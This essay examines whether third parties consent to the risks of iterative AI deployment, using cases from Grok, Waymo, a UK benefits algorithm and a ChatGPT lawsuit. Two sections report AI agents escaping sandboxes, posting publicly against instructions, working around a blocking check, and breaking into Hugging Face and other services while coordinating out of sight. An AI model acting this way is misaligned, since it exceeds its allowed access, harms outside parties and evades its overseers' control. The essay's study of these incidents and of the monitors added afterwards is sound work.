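# Consent of Third Parties Who Bear the Costs of Iterative AI Deployment

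## What is iterative deployment, and who besides its users can it harm?

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing an AI system in successive versions and using what happens after each release to correct the next. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, treats it as a principle of its safety work. Developers can learn from failures in use only if some occur, and some of these harm third parties, meaning anyone exposed to a system's risks who did not choose to use it. Third parties include a woman whose face appears in a generated image, a pedestrian in front of a driverless car, the owner of a computer that somebody attacks with an AI tool, and a job applicant scored by a program.

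When may developers expose third parties to risk without their consent? Similar questions arose long before AI, about cars, power stations and drugs. Iterative deployment differs in that developers present the exposure itself as part of the safety method, so their argument for it comes first.

### The argument for releasing early

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities, to arrive in a single jump. If that were right, the only way to prepare would be to practice on weak systems by treating them with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did when it at first declined to release GPT-2, an early language model. The company now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is that smooth, each system resembles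 the one before it, so people can learn about future systems by using current ones.

The argument then has four steps. Laboratory tests miss failures because nobody who writes a test can think of everything people will do with a system. Actual use reveals those failures. Early systems do limited damage because they are weaker than later ones and the developer can start with few users. Each correction makes the next system safer.

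Decent evidence supports the claims about tests and use. When OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to outside developers in June 2020, it had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious software. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) lists other misuses that appeared, including spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. The company had also capped the length of generated texts because it thought propagandists would want long ones. A pilot study then found that the cap had little effect on violations of the company's rules.

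The claim about limited damage matters most to third parties. The claim is that harm will be limited enough in size and spread for society to correct the system afterwards. Smooth progress makes this plausible for a while but doesn't guarantee it, and a loss that is small for society can be very large for the person who bears it. The claim that corrections carry over is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI itself warns that lessons from earlier models, or from different training methods, are useful but not definitive for later ones.

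Third parties barely appear in the argument. OpenAI conceded in 2022 that what is good for a user may be bad for society because of "negative externalities", which are harms that fall on people outside a transaction. Its example was fully automated copywriting, which helps the people who publish the copy but makes it harder for everyone to find reliable information. The later statement adds that societies will have to find democratic ways to decide on such trade-offs, but neither document explains what a developer may do to people in the meantime.

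### A failure found in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes iterative deployment working largely as intended. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods and let a limited group of its own staff use it under monitoring. Earlier models gave up and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox (a closed environment meant to cut a program off from outside systems), but this one often kept trying.

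In one case, staff set the model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to an internal chat channel. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After about an hour, it had found a way out of the sandbox and submitted its entry. In another case, it looked for other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around the check that blocked it.

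OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour. The company paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that follows a whole run, whereas older controls had judged one action at a time. When it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

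This is good evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss, though OpenAI gives no figures for the replay. It is much weaker evidence for releasing systems to the public, because the problems emerged when only a few closely watched OpenAI employees were using the model. The episode could also support longer internal trials.

The episode also affected outsiders. OpenAI closed the public entry quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one produced by a model from the rival developer Anthropic. These contestants were probably glad of the idea, but none of them had signed up for a trial of an unreleased OpenAI model. Limiting who may use a system limits who feels its effects only while containment holds. In 2026 containment sometimes failed with worse results, as when another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of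 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The comparison with drug companies

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi criticized iterative deployment in a 2023 article in The Hill, *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just praised "gradual iterative deployment" at a conference for developers. Mizrahi imagined a drug company, XPharma, making the same speech about a drug with known safety problems. The company would say that gradual release is the best way to deal with those problems, and that people should start taking the drug now to get a feel for the future. Nobody would take that seriously, he argued. Before a drug goes on general sale, its maker has to make a case that it is safe and effective, using trials on volunteers who have given informed consent.

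Mizrahi can grant that use reveals failures. Drug regulation depends on it, and he notes that trials continue after a drug is approved, in larger populations and over longer periods. Other industries also learn from use, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of car airbags. Before airbags were introduced on a mass scale around 1990, engineers tested them on dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. The airbags still caused a considerable number of injuries, mostly minor, which engineers reduced by studying real accidents. Mizrahi objects to the inference that, because use reveals failures that tests miss, a system should be released before anyone has shown it to be safe. That conclusion doesn't follow, since airbag makers and drug companies accept the premise and are still expected to do a great deal of work before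 release.

He goes too far in calling the phrase empty as a safety measure. Releasing a product doesn't repair it, but OpenAI's argument includes the repairs, and the company made some in the case of the long-running model. His point about who carries the burden of proof still holds.

The usual reply is that proof takes time and people die during the delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* uses the example of the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator, to argue that excessive caution causes unnoticed deaths by holding back tools that would have helped. That harm is real, but it is measured in total lives, and a third party may reasonably want to know whose lives those are.

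OpenAI already accepts that systems posing the worst dangers need proof of safety before release. Under its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system that could amplify existing routes to severe harm must have sufficient safeguards before the company deploys it. The company was rewriting that framework by August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* was proposing that all developers demonstrate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The argument from learning, as its proponents now state it, therefore covers only lesser harms, and their disagreement with Mizrahi is partly about which harms count as lesser.

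David Robinson, who helped draft the framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches before he resigned from OpenAI in 2026, thinks that line has already moved. He disputes the assumption that damage will be limited. Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards* reports his argument that iterative deployment grows riskier as models become more capable and autonomous. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

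The drug comparison has another gap when it comes to third parties. The volunteer in a drug trial is nearly always the person the drug might hurt, so her consent covers most of the danger. In a trial of a driverless car, every passenger could give informed consent, but the car could still hit pedestrians who hadn't. Mizrahi also wants the trials to take place in a controlled setting, and only that part of his proposal protects people outside the trial.

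### Why a user's agreement stops with the user

A user who reads and accepts the terms of service of a commercial AI service gives up certain complaints of her own. She might agree, for example, that the answers can be wrong and that she relies on them at her own risk. She can give up these complaints because they belong to her. But if somebody uses the same service to fake a picture of her neighbour, she can't sign away the neighbour's complaint. She would need some authority over his affairs, of the kind a parent has over a small child's, and accepting the terms doesn't give her that authority.

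Terms of service can still help the neighbour, since a company may forbid its users to harass or defraud people. But he has no say in the wording of that ban, and the company can drop it without asking him. The terms may also make the user promise to cover the company's costs if the neighbour sues. That promise settles whether the user or the company pays, but has no bearing on whether anyone wronged him.

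Third parties differ in how the system affects them. A bystander, like the pedestrian, is exposed by being near the system or within its reach. A decision subject, like the job applicant, is someone whose case a system decides or helps decide. The applicant is the harder case because she agreed to something by applying. Whether she also agreed to let a program score her depends on what she knew and what else she could have done, and different senses of "consent" give different answers.

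Express consent is consent that a person states in speech or writing, or by ticking a box. Informed consent requires that she understands what she is agreeing to, including the main risks, and is free to refuse. People often give express consent that is hardly informed, as when they accept terms of service without reading them. Tacit consent is consent that others infer from a person's conduct, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections and hears none. Silence counts as consent only if the person knows that something is up for decision and can object without undue burden. A pedestrian on a street where driverless cars are on trial may not know about the trial, and may be able to object only by staying at home. Hypothetical consent is never actually given. To say that a person hypothetically consents is to claim that she would agree if someone asked her under certain conditions, and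 whether she would agree depends on what those conditions are.

### Risk, harm, and who carries which

Harm is something bad that happens to someone. Risk, in the everyday sense that most philosophers use, is a situation in which harm may or may not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who throws a brick off a high building without checking whether anyone is below. If someone is walking there, the thrower has imposed a risk on her even if the brick misses. Risk imposition is any act or policy that raises another person's chance of being harmed. A third party can therefore have a complaint against a release that never injures her, and part of the dispute is about how strong that complaint is.

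Engineers and risk analysts often use "risk" in a narrower sense, to mean the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity. If severity is measured in deaths, exposing one person to a 0.9 chance of being killed gives 0.9 expected deaths, while exposing each of a hundred people to a 0.01 chance gives 1. Minimising expected deaths therefore means choosing the first option, even though it leaves one person very likely to die. The total doesn't show how the danger is spread or whether anyone accepted it, which are the facts that matter for consent.

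A reliable failure rate may not exist for a new AI system. Long records of use give reliable failure rates for familiar machine parts, but for a new type of part there are only experts' estimates, which need constant revision. A new model is like the new type of part, and a developer who already knew how often and how badly it would fail would have much less reason to release it to find out. This uncertainty is especially a problem for informed consent, because even a developer who wanted to ask every third party could not tell them how large a risk they were accepting.

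Any release involves people who decide that it goes ahead, people who benefit from it and people who are exposed to its risks. An ordinary user largely fills all three roles. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with her tax return has decided to use it, saves an evening, and pays the penalty if the answer is wrong. The developer also decides and benefits, but the user takes this particular risk by her own choice.

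A driverless car exposes pedestrians to risk, while other people decide to deploy it and get the immediate benefits. The company decides to put the car on the road, perhaps with a permit from the authorities. The passenger gets a ride, and the company gets the fare and a record of how the car behaved. The pedestrian may benefit later if driverless cars turn out to drive better than people do, but the corrections that follow an accident come too late for the person the car hit. They help whoever meets the next version, possibly in another city. Over time, most people will be both passengers and pedestrians.

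There are three main accounts of when someone may impose a risk on a person in the pedestrian's position. The individual-consent account permits a risk only if each exposed person has actually agreed to it. The hypothetical-consent account permits a risk if each exposed person would agree to it, or could not reasonably object, under fair conditions. The fair-distribution account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Sven Ove Hansson, permits a risk if it belongs to a system of shared risks and benefits that is fair to each exposed person and works to her advantage.

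## What harms have reached people who never chose to use the system?

The three accounts differ in principle, but how well each one works also depends on whether anyone could have asked the people affected, how far the damage spread, and whether those people benefited from the correction that followed. These facts differ a lot between a woman in a faked picture and a pedestrian, and so does the quality of the evidence. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, publishes how many miles its cars have covered, but for many other AI harms there is little more than a list of known cases.

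### People in pictures made with Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, answers posts on his social network X. Around the start of January 2026, many users replied to other people's photographs by telling Grok to undress the person or put her in a bikini, and Grok posted the results publicly. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes one user who had Grok turn a child's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini. Another picture showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister.

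Two estimates of the scale appeared later that month. The New York Times (2026) reviewed the posts and concluded that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. Grok posted these within nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised pictures of men, women or children, which scales up to about 3 million of all the images made in that period.

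The two totals differ partly because the Times counted only women and meant to count conservatively. Chance explains very little of the difference. If CCDH drew its sample at random, sampling error moves its total by only about 30,000 either way, so the total's accuracy depends mainly on whether the software sorted the pictures correctly. CCDH's estimate for children, about 23,000, is less certain. It works out to only about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could make the true number a fifth higher or lower.

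Neither estimate is a count of victims. As Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out, CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the users' instructions, or establish who had consented. Some of the pictures may show invented people, or users who wanted a picture of themselves, and one woman may appear in hundreds. More broadly, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls harms of this kind well documented but finds little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

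The people in these pictures were among the easiest third parties to ask for consent, because the user had chosen a particular person's photograph, often one she had posted on X herself. X could have withheld any edit of her picture until she approved it. That wouldn't have worked for people without an account, and children could not have given valid consent, but asking most adults would have been practical.

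X first responded on 8 and 9 January by limiting the image feature to paying users. This reduced the number of people who could make such pictures but did not protect anyone targeted by a paying user. X added further technical blocks on 14 January, but Grok's separate app was reportedly still generating images of people undressed. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised pictures of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, and even when X removed a post, the picture remained available to anyone with its direct URL. Both estimates of the total cover the days before the 14 January blocks, so they can't show how far production then fell.

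The restrictions mainly helped people nobody had targeted yet. They came too late for a woman whose picture was already circulating. She needed X to remove it, and X removed such pictures unevenly. By then, governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigating.

### Road users near driverless cars

The best-known injuries from driverless cars happened in 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, and in 2023, when a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The current safety record looks very different, at least for Waymo.

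On 24 September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June. They had been in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, 93% fewer than the 93 or so expected of average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. They had been in 9 crashes that injured cyclists, 86% fewer than the 65 or so expected (Waymo, 2026).

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo counts every crash involving one of its cars in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault. It takes these from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and total mileage in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes.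 It also raises the human injury figure, because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police.

That last step uses a national estimate, which may not fit these cities. Without it, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be about 63 instead of 93, which is still nine times Waymo's 7. Waymo also can't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Closing the gap would take much larger errors than these.

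Waymo has an interest in its cars appearing safe, so independent research matters. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, analyzes crash reports from 2021 to 2024, including only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

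TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) notes that average human drivers are not a demanding standard, because they include drunk and exhausted ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that driverless cars often travel empty, which artificially lowers the injury rate because there is nobody inside to hurt. Empty travel barely affects the pedestrian figures, since an empty car injures a pedestrian just as a full one does. But it does affect the claim that Waymo prevented 87 pedestrian crashes. That claim rests on the assumption that a person would otherwise have driven every one of Waymo's miles, but nobody would have driven the empty miles between fares.

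Even so, bystanders are probably safer where Waymo cars replace human drivers, although they never asked for the change. The same can't be assumed of Waymo's competitors. Companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

Even when the average rate of harm is lower, some people are still hurt. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica. When NHTSA (2026) opened its investigation, it reported that the collision happened within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports preliminary findings that the girl got out of a car and crossed quickly between two vehicles in a queue. The Waymo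 car was doing 17 mph and braking when it struck her. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

Failures around school buses have taken longer to correct. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a bus with its red lights flashing. Waymo announced a voluntary software recall in December, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company thought its latest fixes were enough and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. School Transportation News found that Waymo cars were still illegally passing buses in Austin after several attempted fixes.

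One of those incidents shows why software changes alone might not be enough. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin did stop for a bus, then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, according to Land Line.

No company could have asked all these people one by one. Crash statistics also leave out some of what they put up with. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *It's just another car driving*, interviewed 52 people in American cities who regularly met driverless cars in traffic. Most commonly, they had become more cautious, let the cars go first, or waved and stared at them. Some took advantage of the cars' careful driving by cutting them off or stepping out recklessly in front of them. Companies don't need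 the interviewees' consent to run the cars past their homes. The interviewees were volunteers, seven of them from an internet forum for enthusiasts, so the study can't be used to estimate how common any of these reactions are.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when they escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the company had made both less likely to refuse such work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR after six days of work at OpenAI, describes agents that coordinated a hack over several days on a message board nobody had approved.

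According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), the agents reached five customer datasets that seemed related to the test, along with internal credentials, a database, several computing clusters and some source code stores. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that the public can download. That greatly limited the damage, because altered downloads could have spread the attack to many other organisations. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it advised its users to replace their access tokens.

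Safeguards that protect third parties from some harms also left Hugging Face, itself a third party, with fewer tools while it was under attack. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. It ended up running GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on its own machines.

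By late July, OpenAI (2026) had found that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services, using one to relay traffic and another to store data. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal Labs, a technology company, had also disclosed access by OpenAI's agent. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or on its products, according to its technical report. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, six days after the compromise ended.

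Hugging Face was in one sense easy to ask for consent, because it has a security team and firms routinely hire specialists to attack their systems under agreed terms. OpenAI saw no reason to ask because it didn't expect its models to get out. Even if Hugging Face had agreed, it could hardly have consented for the customers whose datasets the agents opened.

Afterwards OpenAI shut down and encrypted the prototype, put strict controls on its research systems even though this would slow research, and promised to monitor internal tests better. It also reported the flaw that the models had used to escape, so that the software's maker could fix it. These steps should make other companies connected to the internet safer. Hugging Face got some help in return, in the form of access to OpenAI's models for defensive work.

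The case makes internal testing look less safe as an alternative to early release. OpenAI had just described the new safeguards for its long-running model, but it left them off in this evaluation to see the full extent of what the models could do.

### Housing benefit claimants

People affected by automated decisions rarely see the system that harms them. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions uses an automated system to flag housing benefit claims for possible fraud or error. *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (The Guardian, 2024) reports on official figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Over three years, about two-thirds of the claims that the system marked as high risk turned out to be in order, and more than 200,000 people were investigated needlessly.

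The system is much simpler than a modern chatbot, but the claimant is in the same position whatever technique produces the score. She has to prove that her claim is correct, and she may worry about her rent until someone accepts the proof. Checks on claims are a normal condition of receiving public money. But she could have refused to let a program score her only by giving up the benefit, so even a clear request for her consent would have left her little real choice.

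In the department's pilot before launch, 64% of the flagged claims were in fact wrong. In regular use the share was 37% in the first year, 34% in the second and 37% in the third. This supports developers who say that tests give a poor picture of performance in use, but the lack of visible improvement over three years weakens their further argument that systems improve through use. Correct flags benefited public finances, while incorrect flags burdened claimants whose claims had nothing wrong with them.

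The two-thirds figure is the proportion of flagged claims that were in order, not a claimant's chance of being wrongly investigated. The risk to an honest claimant is the number of needless investigations divided by the number of correct claims the system scored. If a program flagged very few claims, most of its flags could be wrong even though it led to investigations of only a small fraction of honest claimants.

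### People attacked by a chatbot's user

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. The medical examiner ruled her death a homicide. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had strengthened Soelberg's paranoid beliefs over months of conversation, including the belief that his mother was spying on him through a printer.

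Soelberg posted videos of some of these conversations, which are evidence that the chatbot agreed with some of his delusions, but not that it caused the killing. When the estate sued, the Associated Press reported that the public excerpts contained no discussion of killing his mother and that, according to the estate, OpenAI had declined to hand over the full record. The public excerpts can't settle whether Soelberg would have attacked her without ever using a chatbot, or whether months of agreement from one turned a troubled man against the person he lived with.

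Nobody could have meaningfully asked Adams for her consent. OpenAI had no reason to know she existed, and if the estate is right, the danger to her grew out of someone else's private conversations with the company's product.

OpenAI has retrained ChatGPT, with advice from clinicians, to change how it responds to people in distress. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, the company estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It found that the retrained model fell short of the desired behaviour 65 to 80% less often across several kinds of sensitive conversation. These changes are meant mainly to help users. They also benefit the people around a user if they make him less likely to hurt them, but OpenAI measured the model's answers, not what users did afterwards.

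### What a count of incidents leaves out

Based on about 800 million weekly users at the time, 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week. The number of others who live with or encounter them is unknown, as is the number of attacks in which a chatbot had some influence. Someone whose son or husband talks to a chatbot all night therefore can't calculate a rate of harm from a list of reported attacks. Pedestrians do have a rate for Waymo, whose 7 pedestrian crashes amount to one in roughly 39 million miles, and can compare it with the record of human drivers.

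A count of incidents can make a system look more or less dangerous than it is. Incidents may rise as more people use a system even while each person's risk falls, which is why Waymo asks readers to look at crashes per mile. The count may also be too low if police and relatives never look at the chat history. Even a complete count would have to be compared with what would have happened without the system, because people with severe delusions sometimes attacked their relatives before chatbots existed, and some users may have calmed down after talking to one.

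The table sets the five kinds of case side by side.

| Who bore the harm | Could anyone have asked them? | Known extent | What the developer or operator changed | Who gained from the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Grok pictures | Usually yes, but children could not validly agree | 1.8 to 3 million pictures; number of people unknown | Limited the feature to paying users, then added technical blocks | Mainly people not yet targeted |
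| Road users near Waymo cars | Not one by one | 7 pedestrian and 9 cyclist injury crashes in 271.3 million miles | Software fixes for school buses, with incomplete success | Later road users, where the fixes work |
| Hugging Face and its customers | The company yes, its customers hardly | Five customer datasets, internal systems and accounts on other services | Shut down the prototype and tightened controls on testing | Other online companies, and partly Hugging Face |
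| Housing benefit claimants | Only with little real choice | Over 200,000 needless investigations in three years | No visible improvement in accuracy | Nobody, as far as the figures show |
| Suzanne Adams (chatbot's role alleged) | No | One death; number of similar cases unknown | Retrained the model's responses to distress | Later users, and perhaps people near them |

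## Must each person exposed to a risk agree to it first?

Waymo's cars drive past far more pedestrians than they hit. The individual-consent account would require all of those pedestrians to agree beforehand, including the ones who are never hurt. That requirement makes sense only if exposing someone to a risk can wrong her even when it doesn't harm her.

Some people exposed to a risk think they should have been asked first. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars being tested in their neighbourhood and threw rocks at them. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, quote a couple whose ten-year-old son one of the cars had nearly hit: "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." Since the car missed their son, they were objecting to the exposure to risk itself.

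### Can a risk wrong someone it never harms?

Philosophers usually test this on a nastier case. A housemate enters a sleeping woman's room, points a revolver loaded with one bullet at her head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the woman never finds out. Almost everyone agrees that the housemate did something seriously wrong, but it is hard to say what, because the woman is no worse off than if the housemate had stayed out of her room.

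In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of a harm that violates someone's rights, such as being killed, would also violate those rights. Pointing a six-chamber revolver with one bullet at someone and pulling the trigger imposes a one in six chance of death, but drivers impose far smaller chances on everyone they pass. Anyone who believes in rights has to decide whether some risks are too small to violate them and, if so, where to draw the line.

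David McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), argues that everyone has a right that others not impose risks of harm on her, however small. He defends this right by pointing to how much it would explain. Whether it is acceptable to expose somebody to radiation in an experiment depends on whether she consents, which is how rights work in general. Someone who walked in on the housemate could use force to stop her, and the state could punish her afterwards. Nobody may use force to prevent rudeness, and McCarthy suggests that force becomes acceptable when bad behaviour infringes a right without justification.

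John Oberdiek, in *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), thinks the sleeping woman lost some of her autonomy, which on his view requires a decent range of options to choose from. He compares imposing a risk to setting a trap. The trap takes away the option of stepping safely where it lies, even if nobody ever steps there or knows about it. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, describes another of Oberdiek's examples, in which the red cars of a certain model explode in use and the blue ones don't. A buyer has fewer safe options than he thinks, even if he happens to buy a blue one.

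But the danger seems to matter more than the options. In Jotwell's *The Morality of Risking* (2018), a review of Oberdiek's later book, the legal scholar Kenneth Simons imagines a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient. It could kill him at any moment, whatever he does. None of his choices has become riskier than the others, but he has an obvious complaint. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, adds that the sleeping woman wasn't choosing anything when the housemate pulled the trigger. Playing roulette on a baby is also clearly wrong, though a baby has no autonomy to lose. Steigleder makes the reverse point with roadworks, which close off parts of a pavement but violate nobody's rights as long as the workmen fence the holes and leave a safe way round. Oberdiek himself accepts that some risks don't affect a person's options, since a trap in a remote forest makes no difference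 to somebody who lives and works in a city.

Maheshwari and Nyholm locate the wrong in the relationship between the two parties. They take the idea of domination from republican political theory, which counts a person as unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will and with impunity, even if that person never does. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes but could change his mind tomorrow. On this view, the Chandler residents had a complaint because companies controlled how dangerous their streets were and the residents had no say. According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, the companies had moved their trials to Arizona to avoid stricter safety rules elsewhere, and nothing obliged them to consult residents.

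This fits Chandler well, but it also applies too broadly. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park puts strangers at slight risk whenever he feels like it. Maheshwari and Nyholm can say only that there is some reason against doing this, and that the pleasure of frisbee outweighs it. Their view also gives less support to individual consent than it first seems to. The remedy for domination is a check on the powerful party, which could be a veto for each resident or an authority that could revoke the companies' permits. Maheshwari and Nyholm recommend giving the people at risk a role in the decision, which is much less than requiring each of them to agree.

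A sceptic can reply that people exposed to a risk can complain only of harm and the fear of it. Steigleder sets out an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry that talk of risk often just reflects what people don't know. Suppose that a toxin makes 25% of the adults who breathe it ill, and that who falls ill depends entirely on some undiscovered feature of their bodies. The other 75% were never going to fall ill. Saying that each adult faced a 25% risk describes the observer's ignorance, which doesn't itself injure anyone. Bowen also denies that risk is a harm. He argues that people want to avoid risks because they don't want to get hurt, so someone who comes through unhurt has got what she really wanted.

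This is persuasive about harm, but neither Perry nor Bowen concludes that imposing a risk is innocent. Steigleder gives an example that shows why they shouldn't. Two men find a pistol. One of them, without knowing whether it is loaded, aims it at the other and pulls the trigger. The pistol is empty, so there was never any chance of a shot. He still shouldn't have done it, because for all he knew it was loaded.

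So putting someone's life at risk can wrong her even if the risk does her no damage, and the parents in Chandler may have had a real complaint. But this doesn't mean that only their agreement could have justified the risk. Steigleder's own principle is that nobody may expose others to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reason, and a reason can be sufficient even if nobody has agreed to the risk.

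### The case for asking everyone

The individual-consent account goes further, and it looks strongest in medical research. A researcher may not enrol a competent adult in a trial without her consent, even if the risk is small and the results would help thousands. She can refuse for a bad reason or for none, even if the trial can't run without her, and she can withdraw later.

Now suppose that the researcher deliberately infects volunteers with a disease that might spread to their neighbours. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (Steel, 2026) sets out, but goes on to reject, an argument for asking the neighbours too. The argument starts from the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch's observation that the volunteers and the neighbours are moral equals. If the researcher needs a volunteer's permission to endanger her, it is odd that he can endanger her neighbour without the neighbour's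 permission. The same reasoning applies to driverless cars, since pedestrians and passengers are also moral equals.

Defenders of the account also have a good reply to appeals to total benefits. Suppose a company can show that its cars will halve road deaths. The people who benefit are those whom human drivers would otherwise have killed. A particular pedestrian may belong to a minority whom the cars make less safe, perhaps because she is blind and they are bad at recognising her cane. She knows things about her own life that the company doesn't, and the surest way to learn them is to ask her.

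### What happens when everyone has a veto

Requiring every exposed person's consent gives each of them a veto, because consent means little if nobody can withhold it. If imposing any risk without consent violates a right, nearly all ordinary activity is forbidden, a problem Holm (2016) discusses in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of a man who puts bread in his toaster and so creates some chance, perhaps one in billions, of a fire that kills his neighbour. Nobody thinks he needs the neighbour's consent to make toast. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a man who forbids a woman in his town to drive, while she forbids him to heat his house with coal because the fumes are bad for her health.

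The numbers are hopeless even when people are very agreeable. Suppose that a release exposes a million people, and that each of them independently agrees with probability 0.9999. The chance that they all agree is

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10^−44,

or about 4 in 10^44. On average, 100 people would refuse, and one is enough. For an even chance of unanimity, the probability that any given person refused would have to be no more than about one in 1.4 million. Even in a small town of 10,000 people, each agreeing with probability 0.9999, the chance of unanimity is only 37%.

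Neighbours hear the same news and talk to each other, so they tend to give the same answer, which makes unanimity likelier than if they decided independently, as the calculation assumes. But that is little help where a few people are firmly opposed, as in Chandler, where some residents threw rocks. The calculation also assumes that a company needs to get consent only once, but people move in, children grow up, and anyone who agreed may change her mind. Iterative deployment makes this worse, because each new version carries different risks and would presumably need fresh consent.

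A defender of the requirement could accept all this and say that a project without everyone's agreement perhaps shouldn't go ahead, just as a medical trial can't. Steel answers with an example in which doing nothing is also dangerous. Leaving his apartment to drive somewhere very slightly raises a pedestrian's risk of death, and staying in very slightly raises the chance that his floor collapses and kills the neighbour downstairs. He has to do one or the other, so if the pedestrian and the neighbour each have a veto and use it, everything he can do is forbidden.

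AI companies sometimes face choices like this, as with the safeguards that hindered Hugging Face's investigation. Looser safeguards would help the victims of an attack but also help attackers break into other people's computers. If everyone affected had a veto, a company could neither loosen the safeguards nor keep them as they are.

The parallel is imperfect because steel has to be somewhere, whereas a company doesn't have to offer a model, and withholding a useful tool from someone doesn't usually endanger her. The mutual veto is therefore a weaker objection to a ban on new AI systems than to a ban on all risky activity. But a defender of the ban can't easily limit it to new systems. Human drivers never got pedestrians' consent either, so anyone who would ban driverless cars for lack of consent but allow human driving needs a further principle to distinguish the two.

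### Exempting small risks

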